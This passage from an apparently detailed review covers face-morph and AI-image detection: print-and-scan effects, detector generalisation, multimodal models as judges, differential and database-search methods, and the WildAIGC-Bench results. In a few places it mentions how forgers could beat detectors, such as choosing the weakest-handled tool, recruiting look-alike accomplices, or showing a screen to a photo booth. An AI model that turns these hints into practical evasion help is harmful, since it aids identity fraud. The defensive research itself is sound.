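| hdalaplace-001 | 45 | 3 | 46 | 38 |
| ntnussl-001 | 2 | 78 | 2 | 54 |
| ntnussl-002 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| hdalbp-005 | 16 | 36 | 8 | 76 |
| hdaprnu-004 | 51 | 5 | 33 | 87 |
| hdalbp-006 | 2 | 47 | 0 | 90 |
| hdabsif-004 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| hdaprnu-002 | 0 | 88 | 0 | 100 |

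Seven of the nine detectors flagged more than half of the genuine scans. Ngan and colleagues concluded that most detectors classified nearly any scan as a morph. Three of the seven had already flagged more than three quarters of the genuine photos when they were still digital files, so printing was not always the cause. Printing and scanning had the clearest effect on ntnussl-002, which flagged none of the digital photos but flagged every morph and 75% of the genuine photos once they were scanned.

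By contrast, the University of Bologna's unibo-000 missed more morphs after they were printed and scanned. Ngan and colleagues write that its miss rate "increased by 49%". Their tables show a rise of 49 percentage points, from 0% to 49%, or about 30 of the 61 morphs.

Over the same step, unibo-000's false alarms fell from 64% to 5%, so its balanced accuracy went from 68% to 73%. There are too few photos for that difference to mean much, but accuracy clearly did not collapse. NIST tells each detector whether a photo is a scan, and Ferrara and colleagues, who built unibo-000, explain that they submitted one neural network for digital photos and another for scans. The 49-point change is therefore a difference between two networks and does not measure what printing does to either of them.

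Paulo and colleagues contrast the NIST results with those of FD-MAD, which they say fails by missing morphs. Equal error rates alone can't show this, because they are measured at the threshold where the rates of misses and false alarms are equal. But the scores are in reversed order, so if an agency sets its threshold using genuine scans, any threshold that accepts even one of the 204 genuine photos also accepts every morph from the three generative tools. If the agency keeps its old threshold from digital photos, the detector could either miss morphs or flag genuine photos, depending on whether scanning raises or lowers the scores overall.

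An office whose detector flags most of its scans will notice within a day and can turn the detector off or change the threshold, but a detector that passes every morph looks the same as one that has no morphs to find. Ngan and colleagues' results are also old and come from a very small set. Paulo and colleagues list 2,739 genuine scans and 3,604 morphs for NIST's test, so the set has evidently grown since.

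### Training on scans, real and simulated

One remedy is to train detectors on scans. Neddo and colleagues printed and scanned 12,795 images, then trained three versions of the same detector, one on digital photos, one on scans, and one on both. All the morphs in the training data came from OpenCV. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the digital-only version missed 71% of scanned OpenCV morphs, 98% of scanned morphs from StyleGAN2, a generative model, and 50% of scanned diffusion morphs. The version trained on both missed 0%, 7%, and 7%, respectively.

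Mixed training made the detector worse at catching diffusion morphs in digital photos, raising its miss rate from 56% to 92%. The training and test scans also came from the same printer and scanner, so the experiment does not show how well the benefit would carry over to other equipment.

Training only on scans isn't a safe alternative for an agency that also accepts uploads. The detector trained this way did well when the morphs and genuine photos were both scanned, but when both were digital, it missed 27% of OpenCV morphs and 78% of StyleGAN2 morphs.

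Printing thousands of photos by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to simulate the process. Ferrara and colleagues use a simple model with no training of its own. It blurs the photo slightly, adds noise that is stronger near edges, and changes each brightness value *v* according to the formula

$$K(v) = \omega\,(v-\beta_x)^{\gamma} + \beta_K + \text{noise}$$

With their settings (ω = 15.5, γ = 0.5, and both β values 20), a mid-grey of 128 out of 255 becomes about 181, while white stays close to white. They chose the settings by eye to make the output resemble a set of real scans, and later tested on those same scans, which makes the test a little easier than one with scans from an unknown office.

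Ferrara and colleagues tested their networks on those scans, 130 of genuine photos and 100 of morphs. Adding simulated scans to the training data lowered the equal error rate in all eight comparisons. Their best network's equal error rate fell from 11.3% to 6.1%, while its accuracy rose much more, from 56.5% to 93.5%.

The gap between those two improvements comes mostly from thresholds. Networks trained only on digital photos gave nearly all the scans scores at the "morph" end of the scale. One of them, AlexNet, had an accuracy of 43.5%, the same as a program would get on this set by calling every photo a morph. But its equal error rate was around 30%, so its scores still partly separated morphs from genuine photos. An office could recover part of the lost accuracy without retraining by resetting the threshold on its own genuine scans. The simulated scans also improved how well the scores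 ranked morphs above genuine photos, but not enough for uses where very few morphs can be missed. To miss only 1% of morphs, the best network would still have had to flag 44% of the genuine photos, down from 63%.

Results were much worse on SOTAMD, a harder benchmark whose scans come from several processing pipelines modelled on different countries' passport procedures. The network trained with simulated scans had an equal error rate of 37.1%. That was the lowest of the four detectors compared, but to miss no more than 10% of morphs it would have had to flag every genuine photo. Ferrara and colleagues' network for digital photos did about as badly on the benchmark's digital images, at 39.0%, which suggests that the morphs and source photos were difficult even without printing and scanning. Unfamiliar printers and scanners are therefore probably not the main reason for the errors, and simulated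 scans cannot make up for training data that lacks morphs made with the forger's software.

Tapia and colleagues tried two other ways of imitating a scan. They trained a generative model to turn digital photos into scan-like images. They also printed and scanned 50 patches of solid colour and subtracted the known colour from each, which left only the texture of the paper, printer and scanner. They could then add this texture to any digital photo. People can use the same sort of software to hide traces of generation from a detector.

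Researchers trained simple classifiers on morphs from four tools, adding simulated scans made with a generative model or a texture method to the real scans. For morphs from the University of Bologna's tool, a classifier based on image frequencies had an average equal error rate of about 41% when trained on real scans alone. The headline equal error rates after adding simulated scans were 3.84% with the generative model and 1.92% with the texture method.

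There are reasons to doubt those figures. Tapia and colleagues describe holding out one morphing tool at a time and testing on it, but their results list three test tools for each tool left out, so it isn't clear which morphs the detectors hadn't seen in training. The results also vary widely. With the texture method, one classifier based on image noise had an error rate of 0% in one round and almost 50% in another. And because the simulated images enlarged the training set, some of the gain may come just from having more examples. A fair comparison would add the same number of ordinary digital photos or real scans instead.

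None of the eight detectors in the MAD22-PS study had trained on scans, real or simulated. Paulo and colleagues deliberately left out such training and ask others not to train on their collection, so that it can serve as a test for detectors trained on scans made elsewhere. Such a test would show whether training on simulated scans helps detect morphs from a printer that nobody modelled. It would need more printers and cheaper paper to cover what applicants send in, since the person who submits a morph also chooses how to print it.

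## Morph detectors built to work on unseen tools

Adding more morphs and scans to the training data helps only with the tools and printers that the developer included. Several newer designs can be trained without examples from the forger's tool, and some without any morphs. They differ mainly in the signal they use to detect a morph.

### Simulating the flaws

Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana built SelfMAD, a single-image detector, by training it on genuine photos with added flaws of the kind morphing causes. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes this as making the evidence of a morph without making the morph. For example, blending a photo with a slightly shifted copy of itself would give it the doubled edges and softened skin of a morph, though the face would still belong to one person. Because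 no morphing tool made these images, a detector trained on them cannot learn the marks of a particular tool.

Ivanovska and Štruc (2026), in *Emergent Morphing Attack Detection in Open Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran SelfMAD on nine sets of morphs, each made with a different method. Its average equal error rate was 3.6%. Three detectors trained on a large collection of synthetic faces, all morphed with one landmark method, averaged 12.7%, 19.4% and 25.6% on the same sets.

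Training on many tools also seems to work fairly well. UBO-R3, a detector from the University of Bologna, was trained on a wide variety of morphs. It averaged 5.4% on four of the nine sets, compared with 4.4% for SelfMAD on the same four. Ivanovska and Štruc do not say whether UBO-R3's training data included any of the morphing methods used in those sets.

SelfMAD made no errors on morphs from the landmark-based tools FaceMorpher and OpenCV, but its error rate was 10.3% on StyleGAN2 and 7.6% on Greedy-DiM, a diffusion method. To miss only 5% of the Greedy-DiM morphs, it would have had to flag 38% of the genuine photos. The simulated flaws presumably resemble the traces left by some tools more than others.

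*Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result, with each detector's threshold fixed before the test. The average of SelfMAD's miss rate and false-alarm rate was 6.5% when the test faces came from the same collection as the training faces, and 12.9% when they came from another. The morphs and photos also differed from those in the Ljubljana test, so the fixed threshold is probably only part of the reason for the higher figures.

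SelfMAD++, which did best on scans in the MAD22-PS test, is a newer version of the same idea.

### Features from large pretrained models

Another option is to start with a vision model already trained on ordinary pictures. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Attack-Agnostic Features for Morphing Attack Detection*, Colbois and Marcel used five such models, none of which had trained on morphs. They included CLIP, which R-FLoRA also uses, and DINOv2, which learned general image features without labels.

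They left the models unchanged and used each one to convert face photos into lists of numbers. They then trained a simple linear classifier to separate the lists for morphs from those for genuine photos. Only this small classifier was trained on morphs, so it had limited capacity to memorise the traces left by one tool.

For the held-out test, Colbois and Marcel sorted five morphing methods into three families: landmark, diffusion and those based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), the type of generator behind StyleGAN. They trained each detector on one family and tested it on the other two. The table gives equal error rates, in percent, on faces from FFHQ, a varied collection of Flickr photos. MixFaceNet is a conventional detector that learned directly from the images.

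| Trained on | Tested on | CLIP features | MixFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | GAN | 0.9 | 18.1 |
| Landmark | Diffusion | 8.3 | 33.8 |
| GAN | Landmark | 5.7 | 24.1 |
| GAN | Diffusion | 7.9 | 34.6 |
| Diffusion | Landmark | 7.8 | 26.2 |
| Diffusion | GAN | 1.2 | 26.2 |

The average is 5.3% for CLIP features and 27.1% for MixFaceNet. On the families they had trained on, the averages were 0.5% and 2.8%.

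CLIP's advantage disappeared on FRGC, a collection of frontal portraits with consistent lighting and backgrounds. The average error on unseen families there was 2.7% with CLIP features and 1.1% with MixFaceNet. Passport photos have the plain pose of FRGC but come from many different cameras, so neither collection matches them closely.

Pretrained features also helped detect morphs that had been printed and scanned. Colbois and Marcel trained on digital FRGC images from all three families and tested on scans, including those of morphs from MIPGAN, a tool they had left out of training. The error rate on the MIPGAN scans was 5.6% with DINOv2 features, 15.0% with CLIP features and 50.2% with MixFaceNet. All the prints and scans came from one office machine.

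The same features allow a detector to learn from genuine photos alone. Colbois and Marcel fitted a statistical model to the features of genuine photos and flagged any photo that the model rated as unlikely. With features from DNADet, a network trained to recognise blurring, compression and similar changes, the error rate on FRGC was below 1% for all three families of morphs. On FFHQ it was between 27% and 33%. When genuine photos vary a lot, a photo that the model rates as unlikely is often genuine. The researchers also used some morphs to choose the statistical model's settings, so the FRGC result does not come entirely from genuine photos.

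Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues repeated the linear-classifier experiment with 30 vision models. Only EVA-CLIP-8B had a lower average error (5.0%) than SelfMAD (11.3%). When they also adjusted the models slightly on morphs, 16 of the 30 did better than SelfMAD. But their tests mostly changed the collection of faces and kept the morphing methods the same, and they warn against treating the results as evidence about unseen methods.

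### General-purpose models without morph training

Chatbots that accept images can assess a passport photo without special training. Ivanovska and Štruc showed 19 openly available models one face at a time and asked whether it was a morph. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. They used the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the detector's score, rather than relying on the written answer alone.

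The best of the 19 models, LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B, had an average equal error rate of 2.75% on the nine sets of morphs, lower than SelfMAD's. But the next best averaged 6.8%, the average over all 19 was 19.5%, and the worst reached 40.9%. Choosing the best model by its results on the test images makes it look better than it would on new images.

The winner would also have been hard to pick in advance. Larger models did not do consistently better. The winner had an error rate of 0.5% on Morph-PIPE, a diffusion method, but a version of LLaVA with a different language model had an error rate of 40%. More detailed instructions about where to look and what flaws to expect generally made the small and medium-sized models worse.

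Six months later, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested 16 models, including the February winner, and got much worse results. They asked each model to write a score between 0 and 1 and set the decision threshold using separate photos. The best model had an average error of 19.4%, the February winner had 31.9%, and several models were close to guessing. Both studies included morphs of faces from FRLL, a small collection of studio portraits. On the FRLL morphs, the February winner had equal error rates of at most 5.4% across five sets in the February study, but an average error of 41.1% in the later one.

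The two studies' numbers are not directly comparable because they used different prompts and error measures, and their morphing methods only partly overlapped. But how the score is obtained clearly matters. When Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for four of their models, each model's average error fell. For InternVL3-8B, the best of the 16 models, it fell from 19.4% to 13.1%.

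They conclude that prompting alone does not make an off-the-shelf model a usable detector. That seems right for the open models tested so far. The February result shows that a model can extract useful information about morphs without being trained to detect them, but an agency would still need labelled morphs to find out which model and prompt to trust. Some of the public test photos may also have been in the models' training data.

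Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues greatly reduced InternVL3-8B's average error, to 2.9%, by training it further on questions and answers about morphs from five methods. But this meant it was no longer a detector without morph training, and most of the test morphs came from methods it had seen in training.

### Comparing the photo with a trusted one

All of these detectors search a single photo for signs of manipulation. A differential detector instead compares the face in that photo with the face in a trusted photo.

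Ramachandra and Li (2026), in *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, outline two main ways of doing this. One is to compare identity features. A face-recognition network converts each photo into a list of numbers that represents the person's identity, and the detector uses the difference between the two lists, either directly or as input to a small classifier trained on genuine and morphed pairs.

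A simplified model shows why this can work. Treat each list of numbers as a point in space, with the traveller at *a* and the accomplice who applied for the passport at *b*. If the accomplice's share of the morph is *w*, the morph *m* lies roughly at (1 − *w*)*a* + *wb*. Its distance from the traveller is then

$$\lVert m-a\rVert \approx w\,\lVert b-a\rVert$$

An equal blend is therefore about half as far from the traveller as the accomplice is. A genuine passport photo should be much closer, and a stranger's photo should usually be further away. Ngan and Grother describe the same pattern in face-recognition scores, where a score between the usual range for photos of the same person and the usual range for photos of different people may indicate a morph.

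The formula does not depend on the morphing tool. A forger can remove a badly blended edge or switch to a new image generator, but the picture must still resemble both people for them to share the passport. Making the morph more like the traveller would reduce *w* and help at the border, but the photo would look less like the accomplice, who has to get it past the passport office.

The need to resemble both people limits forgers. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, made 40,799 morphs from pairs of people of the same sex, birthplace and approximate age. Only 52% of the morphs matched both people in every face-recognition program they tried.

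The other approach is to reconstruct the second face, which researchers call demorphing. Suppose the passport photo *M* is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the traveller and the accomplice, and the live photo *X* looks just like the traveller's half of the blend. Subtracting the traveller's share gives an estimate of the accomplice's face:

$$\hat{B} = \frac{M-(1-w)X}{w}$$

For an equal blend, the estimate is 2*M* − *X*. If the passport photo is genuine, *M*, *X* and the estimate all show the same person. If it is a morph, the estimate should look like someone else.

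The subtraction also magnifies harmless differences. If a genuine passport photo differs from the live one by *d* because of lighting or age, the estimate is *X* + *d*/*w*, so assuming an equal blend doubles the difference. The detector also doesn't know *w*, and real morphing tools move the facial features before blending them. Ramachandra and Li note that demorphing can depend on assumptions about the blending process and on image quality.

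Newer systems learn from examples how to reconstruct the missing face. At a workshop in May 2026, Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente presented SFDemorpher, which generates that face after training on morphs and unmorphed photos, both real and synthetic. Biometric Update says the aim is to recover the face of the criminal's accomplice. Such a picture could help investigators identify the accomplice as well as alert them to the morph.

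### How well differential detectors do

NIST's results support the argument that detectors depend less on the morphing tool when they compare identities. Ngan and Grother write that differential detectors' accuracy is more consistent across all the morphing methods tested, including those NIST keeps secret. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts* puts their accuracy at 72% to 90% across tools, compared with a range from under 40% to 100% for single-image detectors.

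Single-image detectors therefore do better than differential ones at their best, but much worse at their worst. A forger who can choose any tool will look for the one a detector handles worst, so the narrower range of differential detectors makes them more useful to an agency.

The range of 72% to 90% is hard to apply without a false-alarm rate. In May 2026, Ngan gave a catch rate of about 72% at a 1% false-alarm rate for one of the leading detectors. We should expect some variation between tools, because they differ in how well they preserve each person's identity and the final classifier may have trained on morphs from only some of them.

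The University of Bologna runs a set of independent benchmarks for morph detectors, BioLab's *Differential Morph Attack Detection*. One has 504,000 comparisons and uses morphs from 16 methods. About a quarter of these comparisons form a harder test, limited to morphs that three commercial face-recognition systems matched to ten photos of each person. Another benchmark uses 12 methods and includes photos taken at real border gates or under similar conditions.

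A detector can still miss many morphs when it has a trusted photo for comparison. Ramachandra and Li showed pairs of photos to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked whether the document photo was a morph. They generated 50 prompts, chose the best one using photos of 10 people, and tested it on photos of 40 others. With that prompt, GPT-4o caught all 80 morphs from two generative methods but missed 23 of the 40 landmark morphs. With a prompt adapted from earlier work, it missed 84 of the 120 morphs.

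The winning prompt mostly directed the model to traces in the document photo, such as unnatural transitions, blending artefacts and inconsistent texture. Ramachandra and Li suggest that detecting the landmark morphs may require the model to rely more on identity evidence. They did not run the test without the trusted photo, so it is unclear how much comparing the two photos helped. They also chose and tested the prompt on the same three morphing methods, so the good results on generative morphs are not evidence about unseen tools.

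The prompt produced no false alarms on 40 genuine pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, which would be far too high for a border gate.

### Ageing, poor photos and look-alikes

A trusted photo would be most useful before the agency issues a passport, but often there isn't one then. A first-time applicant may have no earlier photo on file, and a border gate can take a trusted photo of every traveller only after the agency has issued the passport.

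Even with a trusted photo, a genuine pair can look suspicious. Ngan and Grother list ageing, injury and plastic surgery among the reasons two photos of one person may match less well than usual. Poor image quality has the same effect, for example when one photo is a selfie. In the simplified model, these all move the genuine passport photo further from the live one, into the region where morphs lie.

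Look-alikes cause the opposite error, a missed morph. If the two people in the morph are very similar, the distance between *a* and *b* is small, and the morph may be no further from the traveller than an old genuine photo would be. Ngan and Grother warn that morphs of same-sex siblings or twins would be especially hard for people to detect. They should also be especially hard for a detector that compares identities. A forger who cannot defeat the detector by changing software could still try to find an accomplice who looks more like the traveller.

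Ngan and Grother recommend that officers respond to an alarm at a gate by taking a new high-quality photo and comparing it with both the gate photo and the passport photo. The two photos from that day should match each other best. If the passport photo still matches the new one much less well than photos of one person normally do, and the passport is only a few years old, innocent explanations such as ageing or a bad gate photo become less likely.

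Some gates record short videos, which lets a detector discard poor frames. A 2026 competition for these detectors attracted 24 valid entries. Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna called the results promising but said the field needs more large datasets.

Morph detection also adds to the false rejections that face recognition causes at a gate. Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate could skip the morph check for passports from countries that take the photos themselves.

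### Searching earlier photos at renewal

When someone renews a passport, the agency usually has at least one earlier photo of that person. Many agencies already have software that searches their whole photo database for a face. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka tested whether this software could reveal morphs without a dedicated detector.

The researchers searched for each application photo in a database of 1.6 million people and recorded the similarity scores of the two best matches. If the database holds one photo per person, a genuine renewal should produce one very high score, for the applicant, and one low score, for a stranger. A morph should produce a lower score for the applicant, and a fairly high second score if the other person in the morph is also in the database. They trained a very small neural network to distinguish these patterns.

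The table gives the percentage of morphs caught with the best of eight face-recognition programs in each situation.

| Photos in the database | Caught at 0.1% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Several earlier photos per person | 83 | 98 |
| One photo of each person in the morph | 74 | 92 |
| One photo of the applicant only | 65 | 77 |

Suppose the agency with a million applications receives only renewals, including 100 morphs, and has several earlier photos of every applicant. At the 83% setting, it would catch 83 morphs and wrongly flag about 1,000 genuine photos. About 1 in 13 alarms would be a real morph, compared with about 1 in 140 for the differential detector that Ngan described. In 2022, Ngan and colleagues found that the best search results at a 0.1% false-alarm rate were better than those of many conventional differential detectors.

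Performance in practice is likely to be lower, for several reasons. The 83% figure comes from a test with 7,808 genuine photos, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means only about eight false alarms. The catch rate also depends heavily on the face-recognition program. With a single photo of the applicant on file, it was 65% with the best program, 29% with the next best and 6% with the worst. Genuine photos taken five to ten years apart had lower scores, which overlapped more with those of the morphs.

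All the morphs came from one University of Bologna tool, with an equal share of each person, and the small network was trained on morphs from the same tool. The network received only two similarity scores, not the images, so it had little opportunity to learn the tool's visual traces. The method may therefore work well on morphs from other tools, but Ngan and colleagues left that test for future work.

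The search also relies on the earlier photos being genuine. They were genuine in the experiment because staff had taken them at immigration offices. An agency that has always accepted photos from applicants may already have morphs in its database. If the previous passport photo was a morph of the same two people, a new morph could match it closely.

For new applicants, the method caught 0.2% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, hardly better than the 0.1% that flagging photos at random would catch. The database had no earlier photo of either person, so the method had nothing to compare the morph with. Ngan and Grother point out that a search could still help if the other person in the morph is already on file. A new applicant should match nobody, so a fairly strong match would be suspicious.

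In their example for renewals, an agency combines this search with a single-image detector, a differential detector and a direct comparison against each earlier photo. If all of them indicate a morph, the agency can reject the photo and ask the applicant to come in.

### Taking the photo under supervision

An agency that takes the photo itself does not need to know which tools forgers use, because the applicant has no chance to submit a morph. Ngan and Grother describe the usual arrangement, in which a trusted member of staff takes the photo in person. To save applicants a long journey, agencies can also authorise trained and vetted photographers at places such as town halls and post offices to take the photos and send them directly over a secure connection.

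Unattended equipment offers less protection. A photo booth can send its pictures straight to the agency and use cryptography to prevent tampering, but someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to the camera. The booth therefore also needs a detector for screens and printed pictures, which an attacker can try to fool. Phone apps have the same weakness, and an attacker may also try to feed a false image directly into the app.

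Supervised capture takes staff time and requires applicants to travel, and it protects only passports issued after it begins. US adult passports last ten years, so morphs accepted before the change could remain in use for most of a decade. Border officers will also continue to see passports from countries that let applicants supply their own photos. For those passports, the live photo at the gate may be the first trusted picture of the traveler.

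## Generated and edited images found online: WildAIGC-Bench

An editor checking a picture from social media usually has only that picture, whereas a passport agency can ask for a second photo or take one itself. The picture may come from any generator or be a real photograph with one part changed, and several apps may have compressed or cropped it. Detectors for these images face much the same problem as single-image morph detectors, although an early test suggested that unseen generators would cause little difficulty.

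### Why detectors miss fakes from new generators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a detector on 360,000 real photos and 360,000 images from one generator, ProGAN, then tested it on images from ten other generators. They measured average precision, which, like AUROC, depends only on how well the scores rank fakes above genuine items. Guessing gives 50% when a test has equal numbers of both. The detector reached 99.6% on StyleGAN, 98.2% on StarGAN and 84.5% on BigGAN. Without retraining, it also reached 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after they first wrote the paper.

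Blurring and compressing many of the training images helped a great deal. In one version it raised the score on GauGAN from 67.0% to 98.1%, even though the test images were neither blurred nor compressed. But the generators were also similar, since nearly all of them built images by repeatedly enlarging and filtering. Wang and colleagues expected the result to carry over to future generators only if those used similar building blocks. Their detector did no better than chance on faces altered with a Photoshop tool.

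Diffusion models leave different traces from ProGAN. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) ran the ProGAN detector on images from two diffusion models and an open version of DALL-E. It correctly classified more than 99% of the genuine photos but only 3% to 5% of the fakes.

Ojha and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, proposed that the detector detects only ProGAN's traces and labels every image without them real. Those traces are easier to learn than all the ways a photo can be real. When Ojha and colleagues plotted the detector's internal representations of images, the ProGAN fakes formed a tight cluster, while the diffusion fakes were mixed in with the real photos.

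If this is right, moving the threshold should not help much. Ojha and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best threshold for each generator, which no real user could do, and accuracy on one diffusion model still rose only from 51% to 63%. Accuracy on unseen diffusion models and DALL-E rose to about 82% when they left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its features, as Colbois and Marcel later did for morphs. When they trained the whole CLIP network to detect ProGAN fakes, accuracy on the same generators was only 51% to 53%.

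That remedy has not lasted. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. Eleven of the detectors accepted at least 92% of the genuine photos but caught at most 12% of the fakes. One of them, AIDE, accepted 99.3% and caught 0.1%. UnivFD, the CLIP-based detector from 2023, instead flagged 51% of the fakes and 45% of the genuine photos, which is close to guessing.

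Retraining Wang and colleagues' old design on 12,660 of the new images, about 5% of the collection, raised its accuracy from 53% to 85%. The best detector in the comparison, a new one by Ding and colleagues, reached 88.5%. Old designs can evidently learn to recognize the traces that new generators leave, but only by training on images from those generators.

*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of changing the generator when little else changes. It uses two generators, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5, to make fake versions of figures from scientific papers. After training on real figures and Nano Banana fakes, Effort, another detector built on CLIP, caught 97.57% of new Nano Banana fakes but only 28.40% of the GPT fakes, while accepting 99.72% of the real figures. Across all nine detectors, the average catch rate fell from 83.3% on Nano Banana fakes to 48.7% on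 GPT fakes. When the detectors were trained on GPT fakes instead, it fell from 87.5% on GPT fakes to 26.1% on Nano Banana fakes.

Training on both generators fixed most of this for Effort, which then caught 92.6% of the Nano Banana fakes and 95.8% of the GPT fakes. But very light JPEG compression cut its overall accuracy from 95.6% to 71.6%.

Detectors have a strong tendency to label unfamiliar images as real, but some make the opposite error and flag real images as fake. NPR, trained on the Nano Banana figures, still caught 88% of the GPT fakes, but it also flagged 34% of the real figures. A version of Effort trained on Stable Diffusion images flagged 98% of the genuine photos in Synthbuster, an older benchmark.

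### Collecting fakes that had circulated

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathers images by following news events and online claims, whereas most benchmarks get their fakes from generators or from accounts that openly post AI images. Language models searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and related posts for candidate images, and human reviewers then checked the evidence for each one. The reviewers wanted evidence about the image itself, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph or a watermark reported by a fact-checker, because people also attach false stories to real photographs.

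WildAIGC-Bench contains 600 generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Most of the generated or edited images had been used to support false claims, but some were openly disclosed as AI, such as fashion advertisements. In one case, somebody used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photo, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. In another, somebody added a bus to a real image of a Mumbai flyover to make the bus look stuck where the lanes narrow.

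Yu and colleagues did not use a detector to choose the images. A detector would tend to select fakes it can already recognise, which would make similar detectors look better than they are.

WildAIGC-Bench tested ten visual detectors, which output only a score, six multimodal models trained to detect fakes, and eight general-purpose multimodal models, the kind behind chatbots that accept images. The table gives results as percentages. Fakes that came from a post or collage were cropped to remove text and other surroundings.

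| Detectors | Fakes caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors, average of 10 | 27.6 | 11.6 | 58.0 |
| B-Free (best visual detector) | 36.3 | 3.1 | 66.6 |
| PE-518 | 22.8 | 1.7 | 60.6 |
| Specialist multimodal models, average of 6 | 38.7 | 17.8 | 60.4 |
| FakeVLM | 66.5 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| General-purpose multimodal models, average of 8 | 51.9 | 5.6 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5 | 1.7 | 69.4 |
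| Gemini-3.8-Flash (best overall) | 60.0 | 1.6 | 79.2 |

The visual detectors averaged 58.01% balanced accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the general-purpose models averaged 73.14%. FakeVLM caught the most fakes of the 24 systems tested, but it also flagged half of the real photographs. Even Gemini missed 240 of the 600 fakes.

The detectors missed many of the same fakes. For each of 222 fakes, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors answered "real". These shared misses limit the benefit of running two detectors and flagging an image if either one labels it fake. Pairing a visual detector with a general-purpose model typically caught about 9 percentage points more fakes than the general-purpose model alone, but it also raised the false alarm rate by about 9 points. Balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of the 80 possible pairs.

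### The drop from earlier benchmarks

Yu and colleagues also ran the visual detectors on eight earlier benchmarks that contain both fakes and photographs. Every detector did worse on WildAIGC-Bench than its average on those eight. The share of fakes caught fell by 21 to 70 percentage points. False alarms also fell for five of the ten detectors, so most of the loss came from missed fakes.

The two detectors with the best averages on the earlier benchmarks had the largest drops in balanced accuracy. PE-336 fell from 92.3% to 55.9%, and PE-518, which works at a higher resolution, fell from 95.0% to 60.6%. The researchers built both by training a large vision model on three existing image collections.

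Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a combination of realistic images, small edits and damage from online sharing. They could not separate these causes, and nobody knows which generator made many of the images, so the drop does not measure the effect of unseen generators alone.

New generators may be only part of the reason detectors struggle with images found online. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports tests on 14 recent generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. All 14 came out after the image collection that the researchers used to choose the final version of each detector. Their own detector, FOX, had a mean AUROC of 0.934 on these generators, and a retrained version of B-Free had 0.888. The released version of B-Free had 0.747 on WildAIGC-Bench. The two B-Free figures are only roughly comparable because the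 training data differed, but they suggest that a good detector can handle many new generators and still struggle with images that circulate online.

### Whether a different threshold would help

AUROC, which doesn't depend on the detection threshold, fell for all ten detectors, by between 7 and 45 percentage points. PE-518 went from 0.986 to 0.566, and a detector called PGC ended at 0.463, slightly worse than guessing. Lowering the threshold of 0.5 that all the visual detectors used would therefore not fix the main problem.

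A new threshold could do little for PE-518, because lowering it from 0.5 would, on the whole, add false alarms faster than it caught fakes. At 0.5, the detector flags 22.8% of the fakes and 1.7% of the photographs. The flagged fakes outscore nearly every photograph, which accounts for about 0.23 of the detector's 0.566 AUROC. Nearly all the rest must come from comparisons between fakes and photographs that both score below 0.5, which implies that a fake in that group outscores a photograph only about 45% of the time.

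The same calculation gives a better result for B-Free, about 63%, so a lower threshold would catch more fakes, though with many more false alarms. None of the ten detectors had an AUROC above 0.75 on WildAIGC-Bench, while their average on the earlier benchmarks was 0.86.

The multimodal models answered only "real" or "fake", so Yu and colleagues could not calculate an AUROC for them. Some might do better if they gave scores and the threshold were adjusted, as four such models did when Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested them on morphs.

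### What the multimodal models use

A visual detector looks for traces of generation in the pixels, while a general-purpose model can also check whether the scene is plausible. Given a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi-K3 cited the sign's survival of the January 2025 wildfires, along with irregular letters and flames. GPT-5.6-sol labeled the same picture real, citing realistic firelight, smoke and terrain. Gemini labeled a picture of a flooded Disney World fake because the layout did not match the real park. Several models labeled a picture of a giant octopus on a beach fake because of the animal's size and anatomy.

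The reason a model gives for its answer may not be the real one. Cropping is a better test because it removes some of the evidence but leaves the picture unchanged. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the image as posted and a version cropped to the disputed picture. An author then checked what each crop had removed. The table shows how the share of fakes caught changed, in percentage points.

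| What cropping removed | Images | General-purpose models | Specialist models | Visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label or watermark only | 25 | −23.0 | −2.0 | +3.6 |
| Text about the claim only | 44 | −10.8 | +12.1 | +5.2 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 | −6.9 | +5.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 | +2.9 | +4.6 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 | +8.3 | +8.0 |

The general-purpose models missed more images when cropping removed a label or caption, but cropping had almost no effect otherwise. For example, GPT-5.6-sol rejected a picture of a train because it carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage. It also doubted a picture of two cricketers when the caption placed them at the 2026 final, but not after the caption was cropped out. Over all 126 images, its detection rate fell from 62% to 34%.

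Visual detectors improved slightly in every group. They resize the image or process only part of it, so when a post is full of text, they get fewer pixels of the picture being checked.

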